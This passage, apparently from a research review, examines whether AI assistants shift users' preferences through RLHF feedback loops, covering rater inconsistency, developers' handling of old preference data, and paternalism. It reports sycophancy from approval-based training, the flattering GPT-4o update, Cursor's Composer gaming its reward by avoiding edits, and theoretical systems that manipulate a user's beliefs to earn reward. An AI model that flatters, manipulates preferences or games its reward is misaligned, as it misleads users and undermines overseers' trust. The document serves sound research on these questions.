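*PRISM-X* is the closest thing to a long-term measurement, but it has no random assignment. It followed up in September 2025 with 530 people who had rated AI answers in late 2023. By then, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4 to 2.1 percent. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92 percent of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half made changes, mostly small ones. Of the themes in these statements, only a wish for personalized guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 percent.

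The same people also took part in a more practical test of whether old preference data remain useful. The researchers had trained a small language model on the pooled ratings from 2023. In 2025, participants saw answers from four models without knowing which was which. They picked the model trained on the old ratings 28.5 percent of the time, and the same model without that training 22.0 percent of the time. They picked a version that also used each person's own 2023 ratings 31.8 percent of the time. So after nearly two years of growing AI use, the old judgments still made the model more appealing to the people who had given them. None of the models was trained on judgments from 2025, so we don't know how much better fresh data would have done.

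That result also gives reason to doubt that early data is a neutral anchor. Training on the 2023 ratings made answers longer and raised their sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, so people already favored answers that agreed with them when few of them used AI daily. An assistant anchored to those ratings would still flatter users a moderate amount.

### How much answers vary without any influence from AI

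An experiment on whether AI changes people's choices would have to distinguish its effect from the many changes that have nothing to do with AI. The most detailed measurements of such changes are in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

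Participants departed from their own most common answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadier when nearly everything favored one patient and less steady when the considerations conflicted. If e is the chance of departing from one's usual answer, and each occasion is independent of the others, two answers to the same question disagree with probability

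2 × e × (1 − e)

For e = 0.06 this is 11 percent, and for e = 0.2 it is 32 percent. The higher figure matches the share of choices between AI answers that changed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Close choices were also less stable in that study, where people repeated 59 percent of the choices they had first called "slightly better" and 74 percent of those they had called "much better". People can be inconsistent even within a few minutes. In *PRISM-X*, participants both scored and ranked four models after the same conversations, and the model they scored highest was the one they ranked first only 69 percent of the time.

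Some of the changes in the kidney study were systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the trend was modest. The steadiest participants, 147 of the 404, increasingly relied on whichever consideration mattered most to them. That could reflect clearer thinking or fatigue, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which. For the 153 least steady participants, models trained on one session usually predicted answers less accurately as participants made more comparisons.

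This happened within two weeks, without an AI system giving anyone advice. Repeatedly judging the same kind of question can apparently change how people judge it. A developer who saw old preference data losing accuracy at this rate might easily blame the assistant, so an experiment on AI influence needs a comparison group that does just as much rating but doesn't use the assistant in between.

Asking people whether their preferences have changed is unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychological test called choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap what someone has chosen and see whether the person notices. Fifty online annotators compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. Four times for each annotator, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The annotators didn't notice 91 percent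 of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which mistakenly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists have long argued that people often form a preference when asked, rather than recalling one they already hold. Wu reasonably interprets the result this way, but the 91 percent figure doesn't mean that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed one answer without the other, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice the swap. Some who reported nothing wrong still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

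The result does undermine people's testimony about their own preferences. If annotators will defend a choice they never made, their agreement with a statement they wrote two years earlier is weak evidence that their preferences haven't changed. The 92 percent figure in *PRISM-X* may partly reflect people's willingness to endorse whatever is attributed to them. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices changed what they chose later, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. An assistant that remembers its users and tells them what they like might influence them in the same way, though nobody has tested this with preference data.

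### Finding a small shift among inconsistent answers

Random inconsistency doesn't create a false trend in a large group, because departures in opposite directions tend to cancel out. It does make a real shift look smaller. If a share s of people would usually pick the praising answer, and everyone departs from their usual answer with probability e, the share who pick praise on a given day is

e + (1 − 2e) × s

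When e = 0.2, the observed change in s is only 60 percent of the true change. Suppose months of using an assistant raise the share of people who usually prefer praise from 50 to 55 percent. The observed share would rise by only three percentage points. Researchers would need about 4,400 independent judgments in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If people were perfectly consistent, they would need about 1,600.

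With around 340 people in each group, as in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a single choice per person at the end could reliably detect only an observed difference of about 11 points or more. It would be quite feasible to have each person judge 40 pairs instead, and the same groups could then detect the three-point difference, provided that the correlation between one person's answers was only about 0.05.

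Keeping only the pairs on which people have strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its tests, would reduce the inconsistency but make a shift harder to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the praising answer's score by 0.2 changes an even split to 55 percent. If that answer already leads by 3 points, the same increase raises its share only from 95.3 to 96.1 percent. People's answers are least stable on close pairs, but a small change in taste also alters the most choices on those pairs.

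Close pairs also matter in training reward models. Wu trained reward models on a standard preference dataset after reversing some of the choices. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the narrowest score gaps erased nearly all of what the models would otherwise have learned, while reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps did much less damage. Reversing a random 10 percent of the choices lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it changed which option the reward model scored higher in 11 percent of pairs. A shift confined to close calls could therefore change an assistant's training considerably before the usual checks revealed it.

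The feedback loop may also work in steps too small for any such experiment to detect. In the one-line model, steps of 0.02 score points eventually added up to a large shift, but the first step moved an even split only to 50.5 percent. Detecting a change of half a percentage point would take about 157,000 independent judgments in each group. An experiment that found no effect after a month would rule out a fast loop, but not one that moves this slowly over several years.

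## Evidence from deployed assistants and developers' practice

A shift in preferences too slow to detect in a month-long experiment might still show up in assistants that millions of people have used for years. Developers' reports are also the main source on how much old preference data they drop. In the few detailed reports, developers usually keep old judgments for training reward models but rely on recent data at other stages. When they explain why they want new data, they nearly always cite changes in the model's answers and hardly ever changes in the raters.

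### What developers do with earlier judgments

This explanation predates today's chat assistants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) kept collecting labels during training so that the reward model could keep up with the model's changing output. Fresh labels mattered for summarization but not for simpler tasks that only changed the style of a text.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an openly released model, gives the same reason. Annotators supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta gathered new ones with the latest version of the model before each round of tuning. Meta still kept the earlier batches. It also kept the public datasets it had first used only to get started, which held about 1.5 million comparisons, while Meta's own data held 1.4 million. Meta saw no harm from keeping the public data and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

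Meta did drop old material at another step, but later restored it. Each new version of the model learned partly from high-scoring answers by earlier versions. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the immediately preceding version, and the third was worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem. Preventing a model from forgetting skills is a good reason to keep old data. But Meta restored answers, not judgments, so we can't tell from this episode whether keeping old judgments limits a shift in human preferences.

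According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fitted Llama 3's reward model in each of six rounds to all the preference data available, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the training pairs resembled the current model's answers. The reward model also picked example answers for an earlier stage of training, so a judgment from the first round could still influence the model in the sixth, although the DPO stage mostly reflected recent judgments. Meta also left out comparisons in which the rater had only a slight preference. A small shift in taste changes the most choices on such close pairs, so this filter may delay the shift's effect on the model.

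*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each new reward model on all the judgments collected to date, but took many of the conversations for other stages from the latest user traffic. In one test, Meta trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. The recent prompts led to 10.6 percent more engagement among active users. The paper attributes this to the recent prompts being closer to what the current model produces. But recent conversations also reflect what users now want to talk about, so a change in the users could have contributed.

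The same paper contains a rare check on whether newer judgments contradict older ones. For chats that annotators read rather than took part in, a reward model trained on judgments up to December 2024 correctly predicted 74.2 percent of the choices in a September batch, compared with 72.5 percent for a model trained only on judgments up to September. If raters had reversed their preferences in between, the newer judgments should have made the older ones harder to predict. The check could have missed a small shift because each batch contained different conversations. The paper attributes the result to stable annotation guidelines, which ordinary users don't have when they press a thumbs-up button.

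*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes filtering preference data by agreement instead of age. The project drew on tens of millions of public preference pairs. It trained one reward model on all its human-checked judgments, then kept an unchecked pair only if the original label matched the judgments of that model and at least one other automated judge. If the human-checked judgments are mostly old, such a filter can anchor the data to older preferences by removing new judgments that conflict with them, but if they are mostly recent, it can act as hidden recency weighting because it removes conflicting old judgments.

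Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closest to discarding old data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version of its coding agent, adjusts the model and releases the result. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a cycle of up to two hours for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. According to the same paper, most other companies use fixed datasets or paid labelers and release a new model every few months. Cursor trains the Tab model only on fresh data because the method estimates how a small change to the model would alter its average reward, and this estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current model produced.

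Earlier judgments still affect the weights of Cursor's models, because each cycle adjusts the existing model. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits often kept growing when, as at Cursor, an existing model was trained further on fresh data. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, developed a similar problem without any change in its users. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It made edits less and less often until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Users' reactions to code may be harder to shift than their reactions to a cover letter, though, because flattery can't make a faulty edit work.

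Much less is known about the most widely used assistants. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and three families of open models. Companies gave few details of how they filtered preference data, and recent reports often did not disclose how they collected human feedback. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. So nobody outside these companies can tell whether recency weighting is common in the most influential assistants.

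Researchers, rather than developers explaining their products, have suggested that raters themselves may have changed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) mentions that researchers could collect votes on Chatbot Arena again to reflect "any changes in human preference", but the purpose is to test reward models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists prolonged interaction with the system among the reasons a population of raters might change. It proposes a reward model that adapts to a few recent choices without retraining. Such a model would also follow an AI-induced shift faster than one that has to be retrained.

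### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and "fresher data". OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

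A modest change in how training signals are weighted can change which answer a model favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent and users' tastes stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

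OpenAI doesn't explain what the fresher data were or whether they replaced older judgments, so it's unclear whether the episode was a case of recency weighting. The thumbs ratings were an additional kind of signal rather than newer judgments of the old kind.

Whether the update overshot depends on how one measures what users want. Users liked it in small trials before the release, and OpenAI went ahead partly for that reason, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Judged by immediate approval, the update may not have overshot. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Judged by long-term satisfaction, the update did overshoot. This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots lost much of their initial appeal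 within a month.

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more flattering, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences changed. The model's behavior changed in a single update, most people had only a few days to use it, and OpenAI published no comparison of users' choices before and after. OpenAI then restored an earlier version of the model, so nobody knows whether later rounds of user feedback would have corrected the flattery or increased it.

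### Topics in a year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues, whose formal model showed how a group can lock in a false belief, also looked in real conversations for signs of a loop in which people and models keep reinforcing the same ideas. They used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users, recorded over 12 months by a site offering access to ChatGPT. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They reasoned that such a loop should make the ideas in users' messages less diverse, and that the decline in diversity should speed up when a new model version trained on more recent human data is released.

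To measure diversity, they used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering algorithm arranged these in a tree, from specific concepts up to broad groups. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity score is

1 − log(average of T / s) / log(T)

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and s is the size of the smallest group that contains both of two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if every pair is unrelated, 0.5 if every pair falls within a group of 1,000, and 0 if every pair is identical.

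The average gives great weight to repetition. If one mention in ten concerned the same concept and the rest were unrelated, only 1 percent of pairs would be identical, but the score would fall from 1 to about 0.33. A single popular subject can therefore shift the score sharply, which is one reason to check it against other measures, as Qiu and colleagues did.

The test checks whether the slope of the diversity trend changed suddenly on the dates when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences on what people write about change gradually, so a sudden change on exactly that date suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three switches for which data were available. The results for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo were less consistent, as only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline and one pointed toward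 more diversity. Over the year, diversity on the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The overall trend could have bent because different people were using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1 percent of users and tested whether each person's diversity was lower after an update than their other characteristics and the passage of time would predict. The estimate was negative on all six measures but significant on only two (p = 0.030 and 0.035), and neither meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a simple correction for six tests would require. These two measures also rely on the same division of concepts into broad topics, so they are hardly independent confirmations. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, and one of the others showed almost no effect.

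Even a clear decline in the diversity of WildChat conversations would be weak evidence about preference data, because the analysis measures what people write about, not which answers they prefer. Someone who starts using ChatGPT only for cover letters will have less diverse conversations, regardless of whether they prefer praise or criticism. Someone else could keep asking about the same range of subjects while coming to want praise on all of them. That change would contribute to the feedback loop, but the WildChat measures would not detect it.

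Timing can't establish a loop either. A new version that refuses more political questions would narrow the range of political subjects in people's messages without changing anyone's views. A loop requires that earlier users' altered judgments shaped the new version and that this version then altered people further. The conversations contain no information about the first step, and they may never have entered OpenAI's training data. Qiu and colleagues assume that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general, and call their evidence preliminary. Their analysis also can't show whether keeping older data would have helped, because there was no parallel version trained with more of it.

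### Separating an AI-induced shift from independent drift

A developer could learn more by relabeling old answer pairs. If it shows archived cover-letter comparisons to raters in January and again in December, any change in their choices must come from the raters or the conditions in which they work. The developer should also use the same people and instructions each time, because a new mix of raters or a change in guidelines could look like a change of taste. *CharacterFlywheel* describes one such guideline change, which Meta made after a version of its chatbot had used too many emojis.

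This would give the total preference drift. The developer could then estimate how much of it the assistant caused by comparing raters who use AI a lot with raters who hardly use it. It should group raters by how much they used AI at the start, because people who came to like praise more during the year for other reasons may have used the assistant more as a result. The numbers below are invented.

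| Raters | Picked praise in January | Picked praise in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure to AI | 54% | 63% | +9 points |
| Low exposure to AI | 50% | 54% | +4 points |

If the low-exposure group shows what would have happened anyway, 4 of the 9 points are independent drift and the other 5 are an AI-induced shift. In Bradley–Terry scores, praise's lead grew by 0.37 in the high-exposure group and 0.16 in the low-exposure group, which leaves a shift of 0.21.

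Such a study need not be very large. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers, as in the earlier calculation, 300 people in each group and 40 pairs per person would give a margin of error of about 3 points either way on the 5 points. The margin could be smaller if the same people took part both times, because lasting differences between them would cancel out.

A developer could use the estimate to separate independent drift from the AI-induced shift, which the dates of judgments alone don't reveal. Training on December's judgments alone passes on the full 9-point change, and training on January's alone passes on none of it. To follow only the independent drift, the developer would aim for the 58 percent that heavy users would have reached without the assistant. For praise, this means giving January's judgments 56 percent of the weight. The split between causes might be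 quite different for another trait, such as answer length, and the same weight would then hold back some independent drift or let through some AI-induced change. Repeated measurements would let a developer set the strength of the anchor separately for each trait.

### Where the subtraction goes wrong

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI. People choose how much to use an assistant, and heavy users may be younger or work in jobs where writing styles change faster. If heavy users would have moved 7 points toward praise anyway, the assistant caused only 2 of the 9 points. A developer could check whether the two groups' preferences were changing at the same rate before the assistant became popular, but few people were judging AI answers then.

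People with little exposure to language models are also becoming scarce. In the *PRISM-X* follow-up, only 2.1 percent of participants had never used one. At that rate, a developer would have to screen about 14,000 people to find 300 who hadn't, and those 300 would probably be unusual in other ways. If the developer recruits light users instead, language models will already have shifted the comparison group's preferences somewhat.

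People who never use an assistant still read letters that others wrote with AI, and may come to regard the letters' enthusiastic tone as normal. Suppose 3 of the low-exposure group's 4 points came from this indirect influence. Then only 1 point is drift independent of AI, and the AI-induced shift among heavy users is 8 points instead of 5. Subtracting the low-exposure group's change removes any effect that AI has on everyone, so it can underestimate the AI-induced shift when AI's influence is most widespread.

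Fixed panels and archives also have problems. Repeated rating can itself change people's judgments, as in the kidney study, so both groups would need to do the same amount of rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions might also alter what paid raters prefer. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this effect if it pushes many of them in the same direction, and it would distort the comparison if the high-exposure raters were mostly contractors and the low-exposure raters mostly volunteers. The archived answers will also look dated to people who use current assistants every day. If the praising answers seem less dated than the critical ones, heavy users could shift toward praise only because those answers seem better.

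### Staggered releases

Developers could avoid self-selection by choosing at random who receives a new version first. They already do something close to this. In Meta's trials of its social chatbots, about 10 percent of user traffic typically went to the new version and another 10 percent to the current one, but the trials lasted a week and measured engagement. To detect a change in preferences, a developer would have to keep the groups apart for months and then ask both to judge the same archived pairs. Preference drift from other causes should affect both groups equally, so a difference between them would be due to the new version. Researchers outside the companies could run a smaller experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

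A staggered release can show whether a new version shifts people's preferences further than the old one did, which is the last and least tested claim in the argument for a feedback loop. It can't show what people would prefer without AI, because both groups use an assistant. A developer could also test the effect of discarding data directly by training two versions on the same number of comparisons, one with old judgments included and one without, and giving them to separate random groups. The developer would then train each group's next version on that group's own judgments.

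With the one-line model's illustrative values, an overshoot of 0.1 and an anchor of 0.25, the two groups would be at 0.120 and 0.106 after six rounds, or two years at three releases a year. Their choices between the two cover-letter answers would then differ by about a third of a percentage point. Detecting that difference would take roughly 320,000 independent judgments from each group. A large developer could collect that many, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

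## Whether keeping earlier preferences is paternalistic

Even if a developer ran that comparison and found that keeping old judgments limited a shift toward praise, users could still object. If 73 percent of them now prefer the praising comment on a cover letter, a developer who makes the assistant less flattering for their own good seems to treat adults as unable to judge what they like.

### The charge

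According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically toward another if it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. This doesn't require force, so a doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient can act paternalistically, as can a government that requires motorcycle helmets.

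An anchor clearly lacks consent, since users don't know what data the developer used. It is less clear whether it interferes with anyone, because users can still ask for praise or switch to another assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share of his money with a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to say that the father limited the child's liberty. Nobody has a claim to a particular style of feedback either. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interfering with people's decision-making while indifferent to their preferences. An assistant that helps people decide what to send to employers could be paternalistic under that definition.

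Whether keeping old preference data is paternalistic depends just as much on the developer's motive. Meta kept early public comparisons for Llama 2 partly because they might make the reward model harder to exploit. That reason isn't paternalistic, whatever effect the data had on users. A developer that kept the same data to protect people from flattery would be acting paternalistically.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when people have changed their minds for good reasons that the developer can't see. For example, some may have found that blunt comments put them off applying at all. Using old preference data as an anchor holds back such changes as much as any others. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that transform a person's values, and warn that tying people to their current values may prevent such experiences. A developer would also be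 tying millions of people to their earlier preferences at once, without telling them. John Stuart Mill thought a person's way of arranging their life was best "because it is his own mode", and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he put the burden of proof on whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind.

Weak paternalism, which interferes only when people choose poor means to their own ends, is easier to defend than strong paternalism, which also interferes with the ends. If people pick praise because they wrongly believe it will get them a better cover letter, a developer who steers them toward criticism serves their goal. If they know criticism would improve the letter and would still rather feel encouraged, the developer is overruling their goal. A record that someone chose answer A over answer B doesn't show which of these is true.

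### Which version of Bob to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the dispute mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that one fixed reward function scores everything the AI system does. The paper lets a person's reward function change, partly in response to the AI system, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

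At each step in their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and he remains one only while the system keeps showing them. The original Bob gives 10 points to each step without conspiracy theories and −100 to each step with them. Bob the believer gives 100 points to each step with them and −100 to each step without. Each set of scores applies whether or not Bob is currently a believer, so the original Bob wouldn't want conspiracy theories even if he became one.

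A system that serves the original Bob's preferences leaves him alone, which seems right. But if the developer first collects Bob's judgments when he already believes conspiracy theories, serving those initial preferences means showing him more of them indefinitely. If he lost interest, the system would try to convert him again, because it would still be using the scores he gave as a believer. An anchor could cause the same kind of lock-in if its data came from people whom AI had already influenced.

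Serving people's initial preferences can also lead people to abandon them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him even after he comes to dislike writing.

Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time rewards the system for influencing him. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points in the first step, while he still objects, and earns 100 in each of the next two, for a total of 100. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 100 points and showing him conspiracy theories earns 800. Scoring by Bob's final preferences favors influence even sooner, because by then he believes the theories and approves of his own conversion. Even a single step earns 100 points with conspiracy theories and 10 without.

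Retraining on new judgments helps if Bob has changed back on his own. If he still believes in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more, the next model will supply them, and he will give the same answer in the next round. Similarly, raters in the one-line model stayed wherever an accident had moved them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give the system.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
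|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | He becomes a believer | Influence pays if later approval outweighs its early cost |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | He becomes a believer | Any influence that wins approval afterward counts as good |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | He stays as he started | Lock-in, and misery for people like Derek |
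| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI system | The system leaves him alone | The system can't help people improve on that course, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | He stays as he is now | Clickbait can still pay, and the system can't plan ahead |
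| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, which somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

ParetoUD accepts a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, it selects a plan that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so only inaction qualifies.

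A developer could borrow this idea by fitting one reward model to old judgments and another to new ones, then making only changes that both score as improvements. A comment that names a letter's weaknesses in a warm tone might pass. But when the models disagree, this rule gives the earlier raters a veto, which is stricter than a partial anchor.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't fit neatly into one row. Carroll and colleagues compare it to myopic reward if each reply counts as a step, since training optimizes only the next reply. If each word or part of a word counts as a step, it is closer to final reward, because a rater judges the reply after reading all of it, when its opening may already have flattered or persuaded them. In either case, recency weighting determines which period's raters supply the scores.

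Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either permits bad influence or is too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so the examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The cautious objectives also do better than the conclusion suggests. Carroll and colleagues consider the constrained objective's behavior acceptable, or nearly so, in all five examples they compare. But most of these examples offer the system something harmful to do, such as spreading conspiracy theories or clickbait, which makes inaction look good. Inaction isn't an option for an assistant that has to comment on a cover letter, because any comment takes some tone.

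A developer also can't tell from the scores alone when to protect someone from a change. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI fitness trainer with exactly the same scores as the system in Bob's example. Diana is tired and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once a nudge has got her exercising, she welcomes nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob might nudge Diana, although that risks paternalism. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. A growing taste for praise could resemble either case, so a developer needs more than preference data to decide whether to follow it.

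### Whether discarding is neutral

A developer accused of paternalism for keeping old preference data could reply that discarding it is also a choice about whose judgments to follow. Supporters of nudges, which steer people without removing any options, make a similar argument about cafeterias. Some dish has to go at eye level, so the manager can't avoid influencing what people eat.

A developer who follows people's newest judgments still influences their preferences, but some ways of influencing people are more paternalistic than others. A manager who puts the best-selling dish at eye level influences customers without trying to improve them, and the developer is doing much the same.

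The case for keeping earlier preferences is more persuasive if the assistant caused the change. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free until a government nudge leads them to adopt. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge. Pettigrew argues that their approval doesn't make the nudge legitimate, because it rests on values that the nudge changed. By the same reasoning, a developer can't justify a flattering assistant by pointing out that people like it after months of flattery.

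In the invented comparison of heavy and light users, this argument applies only to the 5 points of movement toward praise that the assistant caused. A developer who also holds back the other 4 points still has to explain why doing so isn't paternalistic.

### Using old data as evidence

Old judgments can show that something has changed even if the developer doesn't train on them. Suppose raters split evenly on last year's cover-letter comparisons. The developer sets those aside and trains a reward model on this year's, and the model learns to score praise one point higher than the alternative. Its average log loss on the old comparisons is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both answers equally. Counting correct predictions would miss the change, because any model gets half of an evenly split set right.

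Using a held-out comparison set of this kind doesn't overrule anyone, because the new assistant still follows the new judgments in full. For the same reason, it doesn't limit a shift. The developer can also override the warning, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

The warning would be harder to ignore if the developer decided in advance how large a change requires an investigation before the next release. If the lead for praise grew by 0.02 a round, as in the earlier run without an anchor, a limit of 0.3 from the original level would trigger a review after 15 rounds. If the developer instead measured the change since the previous release, this drift would never reach the limit. So the comparison set, like an anchor, has to come from a fixed date.

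A review is also easier to defend than a permanent anchor. In Mill's example, someone is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop them to find out whether they know about the damage, and let them continue if they do. A hard paternalist might keep them off the bridge even then. A review is like soft paternalism if the developer follows the new preference after finding that people understand what they are choosing. A permanent anchor keeps pulling people back toward their earlier preferences whatever the developer learns.

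The review could take months, and investigators may not be able to tell an informed preference from a habit. If they find a problem, the developer might still use an anchor, but could limit it to the affected trait and explain why.

### Past and present selves

A partial anchor doesn't completely overrule present preferences, and a theory of how individuals should make decisions offers it some support. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. In making a decision, the person should judge each outcome by a weighted average:

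overall value = sum of (weight of each self × value of the outcome to that self)

An anchor has the same form. If earlier raters gave praise no lead and current raters give it a lead of 1.0, an anchor with a weight of 0.25 produces a lead of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.75.

Many philosophers think past selves should have no weight in present decisions. Richard Brandt considered it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, using the example of Blandine, who prepared for years to be a musician, then lost interest and turned to particle physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practice music and study, and without those sacrifices she wouldn't have won her university place in physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, and argues that people who have benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices are sometimes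 obliged to do so.

Pettigrew's account gives a developer less support than the matching formulas suggest. Pettigrew finds few rules for setting the weights and leaves the choice mostly to the person making the decision, so a developer who sets them for someone else needs a further argument. Sacrifice is also a poor reason to give weight to most preference data. A person might owe something to an earlier self who put up with a year of blunt criticism to become a better writer, but clicking on one of two answers involves almost no sacrifice.

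Carroll and colleagues raise the further difficulty that present preferences may already include a view about how much one's other selves should matter. Someone who remembers why they used to want criticism and still picks praise has already considered the past, so an anchor to their earlier preferences would count the past twice.

Pettigrew's account of temptation suggests a better defense. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with his ability to act on them, though his past values might seem to outweigh new ones. Brenda, another atheist, has a profound experience in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and converts. She is fatally injured on the way home and also calls for a priest. Pettigrew thinks people are much more inclined to accept her choice than Bill's, because her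 values have changed.

People who pick praise may be like Bill, in that they still want honest comments but find the pleasant answer hard to resist. Their old judgments could then be evidence of what they still value, and using them as such would be weak paternalism at most. The preference records would look the same if people had instead changed as Brenda did, but then the old judgments would not be evidence of what they value now.

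Earlier raters were also choosing in the moment, so temptation may have affected them too. In *PRISM-X*, training on ratings from 2023 had already made answers more sycophantic. Asking people again after the pleasure of a compliment has worn off would be a better test of what they value than the age of their judgments.

### Holding people to other people's judgments

Developers pool judgments from many people, whereas these arguments about past selves assume that an anchor holds people to their own earlier judgments. If 10,000 raters contributed equally to old data with a total weight of 0.25, each rater's own earlier judgments have a weight of only 0.000025. Most users contributed nothing to the old data, so the anchor holds them to what strangers preferred.

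The pooled preference can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose professional editors pick the praising answer 30 percent of the time and students pick it 80 percent of the time. If editors made up 60 percent of last year's raters, half of last year's choices favored praise. If editors make up 14 percent of this year's raters, 73 percent of choices favor praise, as in the cover-letter example.

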